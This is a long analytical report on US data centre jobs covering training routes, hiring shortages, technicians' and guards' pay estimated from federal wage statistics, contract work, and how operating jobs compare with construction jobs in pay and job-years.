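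Guards often need a state licence. California requires guards to register, and Allied Universal warns applicants for its job there that they may have to get a licence before starting.

Other credentials are useful but not compulsory. OSHA 10 and OSHA 30, which AWS prefers, are safety courses of 10 and 30 hours. A facilities advert in the career centre of ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, lists as preferences the 608 certificate and training in NFPA 70E, the main US standard for electrical safety. The lockout rules in the pump example make the employer responsible for training, so a new technician can learn them on the job.

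### What AI equipment changes

Racks of AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts each. By comparison, Donnellan and colleagues found that the typical rack at the average site drew about 11 kilowatts in 2026, or 7.8 if a few sites full of dense racks are excluded. The difference affects technicians in several ways.

Cooling faults leave less time to react. Suppose a 100-kilowatt rack has 50 litres of coolant in its pipes. If the flow stops, the liquid warms by about one degree Celsius every two seconds. A technician can't get there in time to start a standby pump by hand, so the servers will shut themselves down if the automatic switch fails. Testing skills therefore matter more than quick reactions, and the controls technician becomes more important.

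Liquid cooling also makes the work of facilities staff, who look after the building, overlap with that of technicians, who look after the computers. With air cooling, the pipes end at the cooling units and technicians never touch them, but liquid cooling runs pipes into the servers. A technician replacing a memory module therefore also has to check for leaks and keep dirt out of the coolant. Facilities staff have to monitor the coolant's chemistry because it flows through channels narrow enough to clog.

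Electrical work at the rack becomes more dangerous as racks draw more power. On a 415-volt three-phase supply, an 8-kilowatt rack takes about 11 amps and a 100-kilowatt rack takes about 140. Swapping a power strip at the higher current requires more training and protective equipment.

An AI cluster needs fast fibre links between all its servers. At one per GPU, the 8,000-server building would have 64,000, not counting the links between switches. Technicians also have to inspect and clean the connectors, because a speck of dust on the end of a fibre can cause errors. This is fiddly but doesn't take long to learn.

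None of the adverts described above mentions liquid cooling. The Meta controls job covers some of its newest AI campuses, yet it calls for experience with central cooling plants, air handling units and evaporative cooling. Companies may be teaching liquid cooling skills themselves, or reusing old adverts. A pipefitter or HVAC mechanic doesn't need a certificate in liquid cooling before applying. Meta does list a newer preference for facilities engineers with experience of using AI tools to improve how they work.

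### Training routes

Microsoft has the most clearly defined college route. Its Datacenter Academy, run with local colleges, offers three- and nine-month courses, according to Microsoft's guide to the facilities job. The company's *Data Center Technician INTERN* role requires past or current study at the academy, which gives students a direct route to work on a site. Microsoft also pays for employees to earn professional certificates.

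Microsoft also supports colleges with equipment. Its *Building a local high-tech workforce with Laramie County Community College* describes a gift of servers, racks, network equipment and fibre testers to the college in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The college uses them on six mobile carts, each a small model of a data centre. This is a cheap way for students to practise on real hardware, although it doesn't include the generators and chillers that facilities technicians work on.

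Oracle's effort is at an earlier stage. *Building career pathways in southern New Mexico* (2026) describes the company's work with two universities and Doña Ana Community College to teach technology skills and introduce students to careers, including those in data centres. It mentions a meeting with local education leaders but describes no course with a set length that leads to jobs.

Several of the best-known schemes train people to build data centres. Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) describes a free academy for welders, electricians, plumbers and fibre technicians in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. Its graduates go to work for Meta's general contractors on construction sites. Google's programme, which began in 2023, covers fibre installation and related skills, and Amazon started a pre-apprenticeship in 2024, according to Construction Owners, a trade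 publication. An electrician who trains this way could later move into operations, but a town shouldn't count these programmes as training for the permanent jobs.

Military service is another route. AWS lists 54 military specialities that suit its facilities job, including naval electricians and army generator mechanics. In *Training the New Tech Workers Amid the Data Center Boom*, an article on the education news site Workshift, the Education Design Lab describes a Texas project to build a supply of workers for data centres and cryptocurrency mines. A related Workshift article reports that many jobseekers wrongly think they need engineering or technology skills and underestimate their own experience.

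None of these descriptions includes the number of graduates who found a permanent job at a data centre, so it is hard to tell how well the courses work. A single building also has few openings. If 15 per cent of the staff left each year, the example building, with about 30 technicians, would need to replace four or five of them annually, and one class of 20 students would fill its vacancies for at least four years. A gigawatt campus, or a cluster like Northern Virginia, could employ a class every year, but a college beside a single building should teach skills that are also useful in hospitals and factories.

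### Whether there is a shortage

Donnellan and colleagues found that 53 per cent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46 per cent in 2025. In Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), 37 per cent named hiring as one of their two greatest challenges, just behind equipment delivery times and costs. Most suppliers in the same survey said staff shortages at their customers had caused delays or disruption.

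These figures measure how many operators have difficulty finding or keeping staff, not how many jobs are vacant. An operator with one hard-to-fill vacancy counts the same as one with 500. About a third of operators had no difficulty with either.

Turnover is part of the reason operators struggle to hire, since it creates many vacancies that have nothing to do with growth. In the staffing survey of 470 operators, 64 per cent had lost at least one employee in the past year, and 57 per cent named junior and mid-level operations staff among the jobs with the highest turnover. But turnover can't explain why hiring got harder, because the share of operators with trouble keeping staff was 33 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. Growth in demand is a better explanation.

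Poaching is common as well. In 2026, 28 per cent of operators had lost staff to other data centre companies and 10 per cent to employers outside the industry. When a technician moves from one data centre to another, the first employer has to replace them, but the industry has as many technicians as before. Poaching also discourages training, because a company that spends a year teaching a beginner may lose that person to a rival that spends nothing on training. This would explain why so many employers ask for experience, which makes it harder for beginners to enter the industry.

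The evidence on pay is thin. In the staffing survey, 55 per cent of operators had increased their spending on salaries over the past year, especially for operations managers and junior staff, the two groups with the highest turnover. This suggests that employers are paying to keep people, but spending also rises when a company hires more staff, and 34 per cent had taken on more new people than before. Colocation companies offer shorter shifts and more mentoring than companies with their own data centres, yet they lose more staff. Pay may help explain this, and so may location, since colocation sites are often near competitors and technicians can change jobs without moving house.

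Employers also look for workers in a narrow range of places. Half of the operators named universities among their top two sources of new staff, while 13 per cent named trade schools and 9 per cent the military. This is odd for American technician jobs, whose adverts ask for diplomas and trade experience, but the survey is worldwide and also covers engineers and managers, so the two are only loosely comparable. In the 2026 survey, 74 per cent of operators said women made up around a tenth or less of their data centre staff. The industry could find more candidates by recruiting more women.

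Employers would be lowering their requirements if the shortage were severe, and Amazon may be doing so. In 2025, it required trade or military training or two years' experience for its *Data Center Engineering Operations Technician* job. In its August 2026 AWS advert for the same job, it asks for one year. This is weak evidence, because the two adverts may be for different grades or sites, and Google still wants five years.

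The case for a real shortage is strongest for electricians. The share of operators reporting a gap in electrical skills rose from 25 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026, level with the share reporting a gap in junior operations staff. Data centre operators compete for electricians with the companies that build data centres, and higher pay can move electricians between them but can't quickly produce more. The main union apprenticeship takes five years and 10,000 hours, according to Quartz (2026), so someone who starts today will qualify at the end of 2031. A beginner can learn to replace servers in less than a year, so if operators are still short of data centre technicians by then, low pay, night shifts and a reluctance to train are more likely causes than a lack of capable people.

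## What the operating jobs pay

Most technicians at an American data centre probably earn between $48,000 and $79,000 a year before overtime. Virginia's operators report an average of nearly $120,000 for the jobs they added in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Both figures can be right, because the Virginia average probably leaves out the lowest-paid people on site and includes engineers who do no repairs.

The pay range for technicians is an estimate because BLS has no separate category for data centre technicians or critical facilities technicians among the roughly 830 occupations it uses to classify American jobs. The table shows pay in the closest occupations in May 2025. One worker in ten earns less than the 10th percentile, and one in ten earns more than the 90th.

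| Role at the site | Closest official occupation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median compared with all US jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities technician, running the plant | Stationary engineers and boiler operators | $50,590 | $78,620 | $125,390 | +54% |
| Facilities technician, electrical | Electricians | $42,640 | $63,190 | $108,510 | +24% |
| Facilities technician, cooling | Heating and cooling mechanics | $40,050 | $61,010 | $95,210 | +20% |
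| Data centre technician, network work | Computer network support specialists | $47,120 | $76,220 | $127,780 | +50% |
| Data centre technician, hardware repair | Computer, cash machine and office machine repairers | $35,910 | $47,810 | $71,730 | −6% |
| Security guard | Security guards | $30,210 | $38,020 | $58,840 | −25% |
| Site manager | Facilities managers | $64,480 | $106,660 | $176,120 | +109% |
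| – | All US jobs | $31,200 | $50,980 | $128,560 | – |

These percentiles cover the whole country and every kind of employer. The bottom tenth of electricians includes many apprentices. The top tenth includes people in expensive cities, so a long-serving technician in a small town is unlikely to reach the 90th percentile.

### Which occupation fits a technician

A facilities technician could fall under any of the first three rows. Stationary engineers best match the daily work, because they also watch over machinery that has to keep running. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 51-8021.00*, on the US Labor Department's careers site, lists their median wage as $78,620. That is $17,610 more than the median for heating and cooling mechanics in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 49-9021.00*. An employer could reasonably report the same technician under either heading.

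The electricians' median is probably too low for a data centre. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, two-thirds of them work for electrical contractors, where the median is $61,570. Electricians in manufacturing earn $74,550, and their work is closer to a data centre's because they usually maintain one employer's equipment instead of wiring new buildings. A fair estimate therefore seems to be $75,000 to $79,000 for an experienced facilities technician and $61,000 to $63,000 for a newly qualified one.

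The occupation closest to controls technician is electrical and electronics repairer, which has a median pay of $74,490 a year. Meta asks for eight years' experience for its controls job, so that job probably pays well above the median.

The two occupations that might cover data centre technicians are much further apart in pay. Wagedex's *Computer, Automated Teller, and Office Machine Repairers Salary*, on a site that republishes BLS wages, gives a median of $47,810 for people who repair machines on site. Wagedex's *Computer Network Support Specialists* gives a median of $76,220, but most of the tasks it lists are desk work, such as backing up data, setting access permissions and helping users by telephone. A data centre technician does the physical work of a repairer on more expensive machines, and needs some of a support specialist's knowledge of networks.

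Some employers may classify their data centre technicians under the better-paid heading, network support. Wagedex's *Computer Network Support Specialist Salary* puts the largest share of these jobs in rural eastern Oregon, at more than eight times the national share. Eastern Oregon has few big offices, but Amazon has a large cluster of data centres there. If Amazon's technicians explain the concentration, the network figures already include some of them. Median pay for network support specialists in Oregon is $68,900, a little below the national figure. The midpoint between the two occupations' pay is about $62,000, and a beginner who mostly swaps parts would start below it.

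### The same skills in other workplaces

Network support specialists are the only workers for whom these statistics give a wage from the data centre industry itself. Their median in NAICS 518 is $76,310, which is $90 more than in the country as a whole. That is no sign of a premium, but it is weak evidence about data centres because most of the industry's workers are in offices. The median is $95,640 at software publishers, $78,170 in local government, $77,810 at telecommunications companies and $64,560 in schools.

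The other occupations have no figure for data centres, but their pay elsewhere shows what an operator has to compete with.

| Occupation | Workplace | Median, May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricians | Government | $79,820 |
| Electricians | Manufacturing | $74,550 |
| Electricians | Electrical contractors | $61,570 |
| Electricians | Temporary staffing and other employment services | $57,760 |
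| Facilities managers | Manufacturing | $129,620 |
| Facilities managers | Local government | $107,700 |
| Facilities managers | Healthcare | $98,190 |
| Facilities managers | Administrative and support services | $95,240 |

The managers' figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Administrative Services and Facilities Managers*. Hospitals are the workplaces most like data centres, because they have backup generators and chillers and cannot close for repairs. They pay their facilities managers 8 per cent less than the national median, so a data centre operator could probably recruit managers from them for an ordinary manager's salary. Recruiting from factories would be harder, because they pay 22 per cent more than the median.

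Electrical skills can also lead to much better-paid jobs outside data centres. Median pay is $105,080 for power plant operators and $95,320 for people who install and repair power lines, and neither occupation normally requires a degree. A facilities technician willing to work nights could earn more at a power station, although there are few of those jobs and they take long training.

### Overtime and night shifts

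The official wages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) include base pay, tips and production bonuses. They leave out overtime and extra pay for night shifts, which matter for shift workers, as well as shares and bonuses not linked to output.

A technician on Equinix's night job in Atlanta alternates between 48 hours one week and 36 the next. US law requires time and a half for most hourly workers after 40 hours in a week, and overtime is calculated separately for each week. Over two weeks, the technician is paid for 76 ordinary hours and 8 overtime hours that count as 12, the equivalent of 88 hours. Someone who works two 40-hour weeks is paid for 80.

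At the stationary engineers' median of $37.80 an hour, that rota pays about $86,500 a year, compared with $78,620 in the official figures. The technician works 5 per cent more hours for 10 per cent more pay. An assumed 10 per cent extra for nights would bring the total to about $95,000, so the same job could be quoted at either $78,620 or $95,000.

### A site with 50 workers

The 100 MW example building has about 50 operating staff, half of them on round-the-clock posts. The next table applies the median wages to each role. The occupations match the roles only loosely, so the table gives a low estimate, using wages for the trades and computer repairers, and a high estimate, using wages for stationary engineers and network support specialists. The $40,000 for stores staff and cleaners is an assumption, slightly above what guards earn. The table uses a facilities manager's pay for all four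 managers and office staff, which is high for the office staff.

| Role | People | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities technicians | 16 | $62,100 | $78,620 |
| Data centre technicians | 14 | $47,810 | $76,220 |
| Security guards | 10 | $38,020 | $38,020 |
| Stores, deliveries and cleaning | 6 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Managers and office staff | 4 | $106,660 | $106,660 |
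| Average for the site | 50 | $54,200 | $67,400 |

The whole payroll is between $2.7 million and $3.4 million a year. Average pay is above the national median of $50,980 but below the national mean of $69,770, which a small number of very high salaries pull up. Leaving out the managers would lower the high estimate of average pay by only about $3,400, because there are just four of them.

A gigawatt campus would pay slightly more on average because it needs relatively fewer guards and more technicians. The high estimate of average pay for its 290 staff is about $70,000.

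### From $67,000 to $120,000

A covering letter to the Virginia Department of Taxation's report gives an average wage of $120,000, but only for the 2,800 or so jobs that operators added over two years. That would be an exceptional wage for a technician. More than nine in ten of electricians and of heating and cooling mechanics earn less, as do nearly all computer repairers.

Starting from the high estimate, part of the gap is easy to explain:

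| Step | Average pay |
| --- | --- |
| Median wages, all 50 people | $67,000 |
| Mean wages instead of medians | $74,000 |
| Add overtime and night pay for shift workers | $78,000 |
| Leave out guards, stores staff and cleaners | $94,000 |
| Virginia operators' average for new jobs | nearly $120,000 |

Dividing a company's payroll by its headcount gives mean pay, which is higher than median pay in these occupations. The gap is 7 per cent for network support specialists, 10 per cent for facilities managers and 12 per cent for guards, so the table adds 9 per cent to everyone's pay. The overtime step uses the Atlanta rota for the 15 technicians on shifts and a 10 per cent night premium on half of all shift hours. It adds only about $4,000 because most of the staff work days.

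Leaving out the 16 guards, stores staff and cleaners, who are usually on a contractor's payroll, has the largest effect, about $16,000.

Bonuses and shares could account for some of the remaining $26,000 or so. The law requires operators to report "average annual wages", while the covering letter refers to an average "salary", and it is unclear whether either includes shares. American employers have to treat shares as wages for tax when an employee takes ownership of them, so a company that took its average from payroll records would probably include them. But it is hard to believe that bonuses and shares explain the whole gap, because they would have to be worth 28 per cent of pay for everyone, including junior technicians.

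Engineers could account for the rest. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 15-1244.00* gives a median of $99,130 for network and computer systems administrators and a 90th percentile of $155,050. The median for electrical and electronics engineers is $125,040. If the operator employed 25 people at $155,050 as well as the 34 technicians and managers, the average would reach $120,000. That is a lot of engineers for one building, but an operator with many buildings in Northern Virginia may well count a regional engineering team. The exemption also covers tenants, who may employ highly paid staff to look after their own systems.

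Virginia's wage minimum for qualifying jobs, one and a half times the local average, also pushes the figure up. In a county where the average wage matched the national average, the minimum would be about $104,700. At the wages above, guards' jobs and most technicians' jobs would not qualify. The rule gives companies a reason to report their best-paid jobs and leave out the others, if they can.

The $120,000 average is also evidence about whether Virginia's job totals include contract workers, as JLARC's economists assumed. If half of the new jobs were contract jobs paying an average of $55,000, the other half would have to average $185,000, a higher salary than nine in ten facilities managers earn. If companies used the same definition of a job for both figures, JLARC's assumption looks less likely than it did from the headcounts alone. But they may have counted everyone on site as a job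 and then averaged only their own payroll.

JLARC's estimates for Virginia give a lower average that is just as misleading. JLARC attributes $5.5 billion a year in labour income and 74,000 jobs to the industry, or about $74,000 a job. That is close to what an experienced technician earns, but most of those jobs come from construction and equipment.

Residents who want to know what a job at the site would pay should ask the company for the starting hourly rate of each role, including contractors' roles, because a site-wide average combines the pay of a guard on $38,000 with that of a manager on $107,000.

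### Contract workers and direct employees

Most of the pay gap between contract workers and direct employees comes from the different jobs they do. In the example, the 16 guards, stores staff and cleaners average about $39,000. The other 34 workers average between $61,000 and $81,000, depending on the estimate.

Whether a contractor pays less for the same job is harder to establish. No official figures compare the two groups inside data centres, but wages in other industries give some idea:

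- Electricians at electrical contractors earn 17 per cent less than electricians in manufacturing, and those who work through staffing agencies earn 23 per cent less.
- Facilities managers in administrative and support services, the group that includes firms that run buildings for other companies, earn 27 per cent less than those in manufacturing and 11 per cent less than the national median for their occupation.
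- Network support specialists at computer services firms, which do IT work for other businesses, have a median of $74,320. Those who work in company head offices earn $80,590, or 8 per cent more.

All three comparisons show contractors paying less, but they probably exaggerate the effect of contracting. Electrical contractors employ many apprentices, and factory managers may run larger buildings. Some contractors at data centres also supply specialists, such as generator engineers, who may well earn more than the operator's own technicians. A technician choosing between an operator and a facilities contractor for similar work might reasonably expect the contractor to pay 5 to 15 per cent less. The gap would be wider at operators that give technicians shares.

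Guards are the clearest case of contract work. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 33-9032.00* lists their median wage as $18.28 an hour. Half of all guards earn between $35,210 and $46,200 a year. That range is narrow compared with the technical jobs, so experience does little to raise guards' pay.

Location affects guards' pay more. According to Data USA's *Security guards & gaming surveillance officers*, guards in Virginia earned an average of $59,479 in 2024, 38 per cent more than the national average of $42,979. Only guards in Maryland earned more on average. Both states have many government buildings and defence contractors near Washington. These often need guards with security clearances, which probably raises average pay. A guard at a data centre in southern Virginia may earn much less. If the ten guards in the example earned the Virginia average, the site's average pay would rise by about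 $4,300.

Some job promises require only low wages. The $16.43 hourly floor in Meta's agreement with El Paso comes to about $34,200 a year for a full-time job, less than the national median for guards. The jobs must also match the local median wage, but if that is still close to the floor, Meta could meet much of its commitment with guards. In Virginia, the same jobs would not count.

### Pay from state to state

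Wages for network support specialists give a rough idea of how technicians' pay varies by state. The table covers states with campuses discussed earlier. The last column adjusts each wage for the difference between local and average US prices.

| State | Median, May 2025 | Adjusted for prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | $76,760 | $75,922 |
| Texas | $66,780 | $68,805 |
| Nebraska | $65,450 | $72,639 |
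| Mississippi | $63,410 | $72,924 |
| Alabama | $61,890 | $69,678 |
| Louisiana | $58,680 | $66,525 |

Median pay in Louisiana is 23 per cent below the national figure, or 13 per cent below after adjusting for the state's lower prices. In Nebraska and Mississippi, the adjusted difference is only 4 or 5 per cent. The adjustment changes little in Texas, where prices are close to the national average.

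Technicians' pay varies more between states than between industries, from $46,840 in West Virginia to $101,750 in Washington State. A company that quotes one national salary for its technicians is therefore unlikely to pay it everywhere. Rural campuses could be an exception, because employers in a county with few experienced technicians may have to recruit from elsewhere, and those recruits will compare the offer with what they already earn.

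All of these wages are American. Technicians in Dublin or São Paulo do similar work, but their pay depends on local wages, taxes and overtime rules, so converting an American salary at the exchange rate would give a poor estimate.

### Whether pay is rising

If data centres were short of workers, those workers' pay should be rising faster than other people's. The next table shows median pay for each occupation over three years. Consumer prices rose by about 2.4 per cent in the year to May 2025 and 5.7 per cent over two years.

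| Occupation | May 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change in the last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary engineers | – | $75,190 | $78,620 | +4.6% |
| Network support specialists | $71,530 | $73,340 | $76,220 | +3.9% |
| Systems administrators | – | $96,800 | $99,130 | +2.4% |
| Heating and cooling mechanics | $57,300 | $59,810 | $61,010 | +2.0% |
| Electricians | $61,590 | $62,350 | $63,190 | +1.3% |
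| Security guards | – | $38,370 | $38,020 | −0.9% |
| All US jobs | – | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

The wages given earlier for the trades come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sources, *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers* for 2024 and *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* for 2023. The BLS's *Computer Support Specialists* gives the 2024 wages for the two computer occupations, and *Security Guards salary*, a page that republishes BLS data, gives the guards' figure.

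Electricians' median pay rose by only 2.6 per cent in two years, less than prices, even though more and more operators report a gap in electrical skills. Data centres employ too few electricians to move the national figure. At the top of the range estimated earlier, the country would have 100,000 operating staff, about 32,000 of them facilities technicians. Even if all those technicians were electricians, they would make up only 4 per cent of the country's 821,000 electricians. Operators could therefore be raising pay sharply without any visible effect on the median. The survey would also miss any increase paid as overtime or a signing bonus.

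The survey is also slow to show changes in pay, because each year's estimate combines six rounds of data collected over three years. The 2024 and 2025 estimates share four of their six rounds. BLS adjusts the older wages to the current date, but a sudden rise at one type of employer would still take time to appear.

Pay at the top and bottom of the scale changed more than median pay. Between 2023 and 2025, the 10th percentile for electricians rose by 11 per cent, which suggests that employers had to pay more to attract apprentices and other beginners. Among heating and cooling mechanics, the 90th percentile rose by 13 per cent, from $84,250 to $95,210, as one would expect if employers were competing for people who can look after large industrial cooling plants. Those employers would include data centres, but also hospitals, factories and food warehouses.

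Network support specialists had a good year after several bad ones, but their median pay in 2025 was still 4.3 per cent lower than in 2019 after inflation. Guards have done worst. Their median pay fell slightly while prices rose, so it was about 3 per cent lower in real terms after one year. A small fall in a median can reflect a change in who holds the jobs instead of pay cuts, but it doesn't suggest a shortage of guards. Operators told Uptime they were spending more on salaries, but that money goes to their own employees, so a guard who works for a security firm may not get any of it.

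## How the operating jobs compare with construction jobs

At the busiest point of construction, a typical Virginia data centre has about thirty builders on site for every person who will later run it. Many of the builders earn more than the operating staff, mainly because they work longer hours, but their jobs at the site last months instead of years or decades.

### How the workforce rises and falls

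The table shows how the workforce on one building might change over 18 months. Companies gave JLARC the peak of 1,500 workers, and the trades come mostly from JLARC's description. The other numbers and the timing are illustrative.

| Months | Workers on site | Main trades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 300 | Surveyors, site developers, excavator and bulldozer drivers |
| 4–6 | 700 | Steel and concrete crews, first electricians and pipefitters |
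| 7–9 | 1,200 | Electricians, pipefitters, cooling technicians |
| 10–12 | 1,500 | The same trades, with crews installing generators and chillers |
| 13–15 | 1,200 | Electricians, cable installers, cooling technicians |
| 16–18 | 500 | Cable installers, testing crews, finishers |

The average is 900, well below the peak. An excavator driver may get three months' work on the building, and an electrician a year or more. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main American electricians' union, that electrical work makes up 45 to 70 per cent of construction costs. Electricians' share of the workers may be smaller if the estimate includes expensive equipment.

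A company building a campus can start each building as crews finish the one before. In *Data Centers Behind Huge Pay For Electricians* (Jean, 2026), Fred Morrow, a union manager in Wyoming, says data centre companies there stagger their projects this way. He expects the companies to keep 400 to 500 electricians in steady work, and he expects local demand to last five or six years.

Tight deadlines have the opposite effect. Fraser Patterson, who runs the construction hiring platform Skillit, says some projects that would usually take a couple of years now take as little as six months. Doing the work in the table in six months would take an average of 2,700 people instead of 900, and each job would be much shorter.

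### Job-years

An average of 900 construction workers employed for a year and a half would work 1,350 job-years. A permanent staff of 50 would need 27 years to match that. The building may close or change hands before then, since JLARC reports that companies usually consider costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site. Over 20 years, the operating staff would work 1,000 job-years, or 43 per cent of the combined construction and operating total.

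The next table shows the comparison under different assumptions. The campus rows use the staff numbers from the earlier staffing example and assume that each building takes as much labour to build as a stand-alone one.

| Case | Construction job-years | Operating staff | Years to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One building, average of 600 builders | 900 | 50 | 18 |
| One building, average of 900 | 1,350 | 50 | 27 |
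| One building, average of 1,200 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Four buildings, average of 900 each | 5,400 | 135 | 40 |
| Ten buildings, average of 900 each | 13,500 | 290 | 47 |

All three single-building cases could have the same peak of 1,500 construction workers, and the peak is the number companies usually publish. A council comparing the two kinds of job should therefore ask for the average number of construction workers. On the campuses, operating jobs take longer to match the construction work because operating staff grow more slowly than the number of buildings. The table probably exaggerates this, since experienced crews work faster on the tenth building than on the first.

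The comparison also depends on working hours. If the builders work 60 hours a week, their 1,350 job-years contain as much labour as 2,025 job-years at 40 hours a week, and the operating staff would need about 40 years to do as much work.

Refits can change the answer even more. JLARC notes that a data centre has hundreds of electrical and mechanical parts that wear out. Suppose, as a guess, that a refit every five years takes a tenth of the original labour. That adds an average of 27 job-years a year. If refits count as construction, the operating jobs take 59 years to match the construction work, instead of 27. If refits count as operating work, they take 18.

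How to count refit jobs depends on the place. In Northern Virginia, a contractor can move a crew from one refit to the next all year, so the work is nearly as steady as an operating job. In a county with one data centre, the crew probably drives in from elsewhere and leaves after a few weeks.

Meta's US data centres have supported more than 30,000 skilled trade jobs and 5,000 operating jobs since 2010, according to CBRE's (2026) announcement of a training programme. If each trade job lasted a year, the operating staff would do as much work in six years. But 30,000 job-years would be enough to build only about 22 buildings like the one in the example, and Meta has 27 data centres built or under way, some of them large campuses. Either the trade jobs lasted much longer than a year or the total leaves out many of them.

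### Pay on data centre projects

Construction workers on Skillit earn an average of $39.33 an hour on data centres and $29.80 on other projects, a premium of 32 per cent, according to *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, 2025). The yearly equivalents, $81,800 and $62,000, are the hourly rates multiplied by 2,080 hours, so they leave out overtime. The workers come from 40 trades and have eight years' experience on average. Patterson attributes the premium to short deadlines, complicated work and clients who worry less about cost. Contractors may also pick the best workers for data centres, which could explain some of the premium.

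*Data Center Electrician Pay in 2026* (Jones, 2026) cites an analysis by Indeed that also found a pay premium, of 42 per cent, in adverts for data centre installation jobs. Jones works for a company that sells hiring software to contractors, but the figure comes from Indeed.

Pay across the whole construction industry has changed much less. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* found no dramatic national increase, and plumbers in the Dallas area, a busy data centre market, earn a median of $68,700, compared with $76,600 nationally. Data centres could still pay a large premium, because they are a small part of the industry. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects them to account for only 4.5 per cent of US construction activity by 2030.

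Skillit's average of $39.33 an hour for data centre builders is close to the $37.80 median for stationary engineers, the best-paid match for a facilities technician. The average builder and an experienced technician therefore earn about the same for a standard 40-hour week. At Skillit's rate, the construction payroll for the example building would be about $110 million, equal to about 33 years of its $3.4 million annual operating payroll.

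Union electricians near Washington earn much more. IBEW Local 26, whose area includes Northern Virginia, starts apprentices at about $26 an hour. The union's *Local 26 Inside Wireman Proposed Changes* (2024) lists a rate of $62.00 from June 2026 for a journeyman, a fully qualified electrician. The document summarises a proposed contract, but the $59.50 that Fore reported in March 2026 matches its schedule. Pension, health cover, paid leave and other contributions bring the cost of an hour's work to $90.66. In the union's Shenandoah zone, the wage is only $42.10.

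### Electricians who earn more than $200,000

The best-known pay figures come from Mike Rowe, a television presenter who described three young electricians at a Texas data centre earning $240,000 to $280,000 a year. Union managers in Wyoming told Jean that such pay is possible but means working nearly every available hour and living on the road. The next table shows the hours needed to earn that much, assuming 50 weeks' work a year, time and a half after 40 hours and double time on Sundays. The $35 hourly rate is what The Texas Tribune reports electricians earning at the Stargate data centre in Abilene.

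| Hourly rate | Hours a week | Yearly pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $35, Abilene | 40 | $70,000 |
| $35, Abilene | 60 | $122,500 |
| $35, Abilene | 84 (seven 12-hour days) | $196,000 |
| $62, Local 26 | 40 | $124,000 |
| $62, Local 26 | 60 | $217,000 |

Travelling workers also receive a daily allowance for lodging and food. Jones found an advert offering $130 a day, which adds up to $45,500 over 50 seven-day weeks. That would take the Abilene electrician working 84 hours a week to about $241,500, the bottom of Rowe's range. But much of the allowance goes on rent or a caravan pitch, so it shouldn't count as pay in a comparison with someone who lives at home.

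Typical pay is lower. Qualified electricians around Casper, Wyoming, average about $120,000 including benefits, or about $82,000 in wages if benefits make up the same share there as at Local 26. Recruiters cited by Jones put the typical income of a data centre electrician near $150,000 with overtime and allowances. A fair range for a qualified electrician on these projects seems to be $80,000 to $150,000, depending mostly on hours and location.

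### Travelling and local workers

Fore reports that Microsoft has electricians who commute from as far as 75 miles away or move temporarily. Developers in Texas have built camps to house construction workers, and the state has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there.

An advert for a travelling electrician in Thorndale, Texas, on the job board RoadDog Jobs (2025) offers $32 an hour and $125 a day for 60-hour weeks, but the job lasts only two months. The wages come to about $19,500. If a month without work followed every such job, the electrician would earn about $78,000 a year in wages. That is close to a facilities technician's pay, but for much longer weeks and a lot of driving.

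An established cluster of data centres can rely on construction workers who stay in the area. JLARC found that many builders in Virginia go from one data centre to another without leaving the state. Local 26, an electricians' union, has doubled its membership since 2018 to more than 14,700, and its political coordinator says its members build 97 per cent of the area's data centres, according to *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026).

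There are few good figures on the share of builders who are local, but that share makes a big difference to a town. If a third of the builders and two-thirds of the operating staff in the example were local, residents would get 450 job-years from construction and 33 a year from operations. The operating jobs would then match the construction total after about 14 years instead of 27.

### Competition with other builders

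Data centre sites fill some of their jobs by taking workers from other projects. Scotty Wristen, who runs a small electrical firm in Abilene and pays $20 an hour, told The Texas Tribune that the data centre had taken five workers, some of whom had been with the firm for five or eight years. The electricians who moved are clearly better off, but Wristen now hires teenagers straight from school and trains them. Gene Lantrip, a local housebuilder, says that homes take two months longer to finish than before.

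These are two firms in one town, but a national survey found similar effects. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports that data centre projects had increased competition for skilled workers at 58 per cent of firms, raised pressure on wages at 49 per cent and made vacancies harder to fill at 36 per cent. It's unclear which firms these percentages cover, because the analysis describes them in one place as firms reporting on the effects and in another as contractors that do data centre work, who were only 28 per cent of the sample. Contractors who build data centres are the most likely to notice competition for workers, so the share across the industry is probably lower.

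Oxford Economics found that building costs rose by more than 7 per cent in a year in markets such as Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9 per cent nationally. Data centres are one of several likely causes.

### Apprenticeships and Meta's short courses

Apprentice electricians are paid from the start and take classes at night or in short blocks. One in Newport News, Virginia, made about $42,000 in the first year. A construction project that lasts 18 months covers only about a third of a five-year apprenticeship, so a resident who starts when construction begins will still be an apprentice when the site opens and will need other projects to finish the apprenticeship.

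Fore reports that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. Local 26 has increased its classes from 300 to 500 apprentices. The limit seems to be how many beginners contractors will take on, and steady work makes it easier for them to take on more.

Meta and CBRE offer a much shorter course. Their LevelUp programme, announced in April 2026, provides four weeks of paid training and requires no experience, according to CBRE's recruiting page. It aims to train thousands of fibre technicians over several years. Graduates work for Meta's contractors, installing cables, racks and network equipment at Meta's construction sites. In June, Meta added the free academy described earlier, which covers several trades. Fortune (2026) reports that it lasts five weeks and that Meta also pays for housing and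 a daily allowance.

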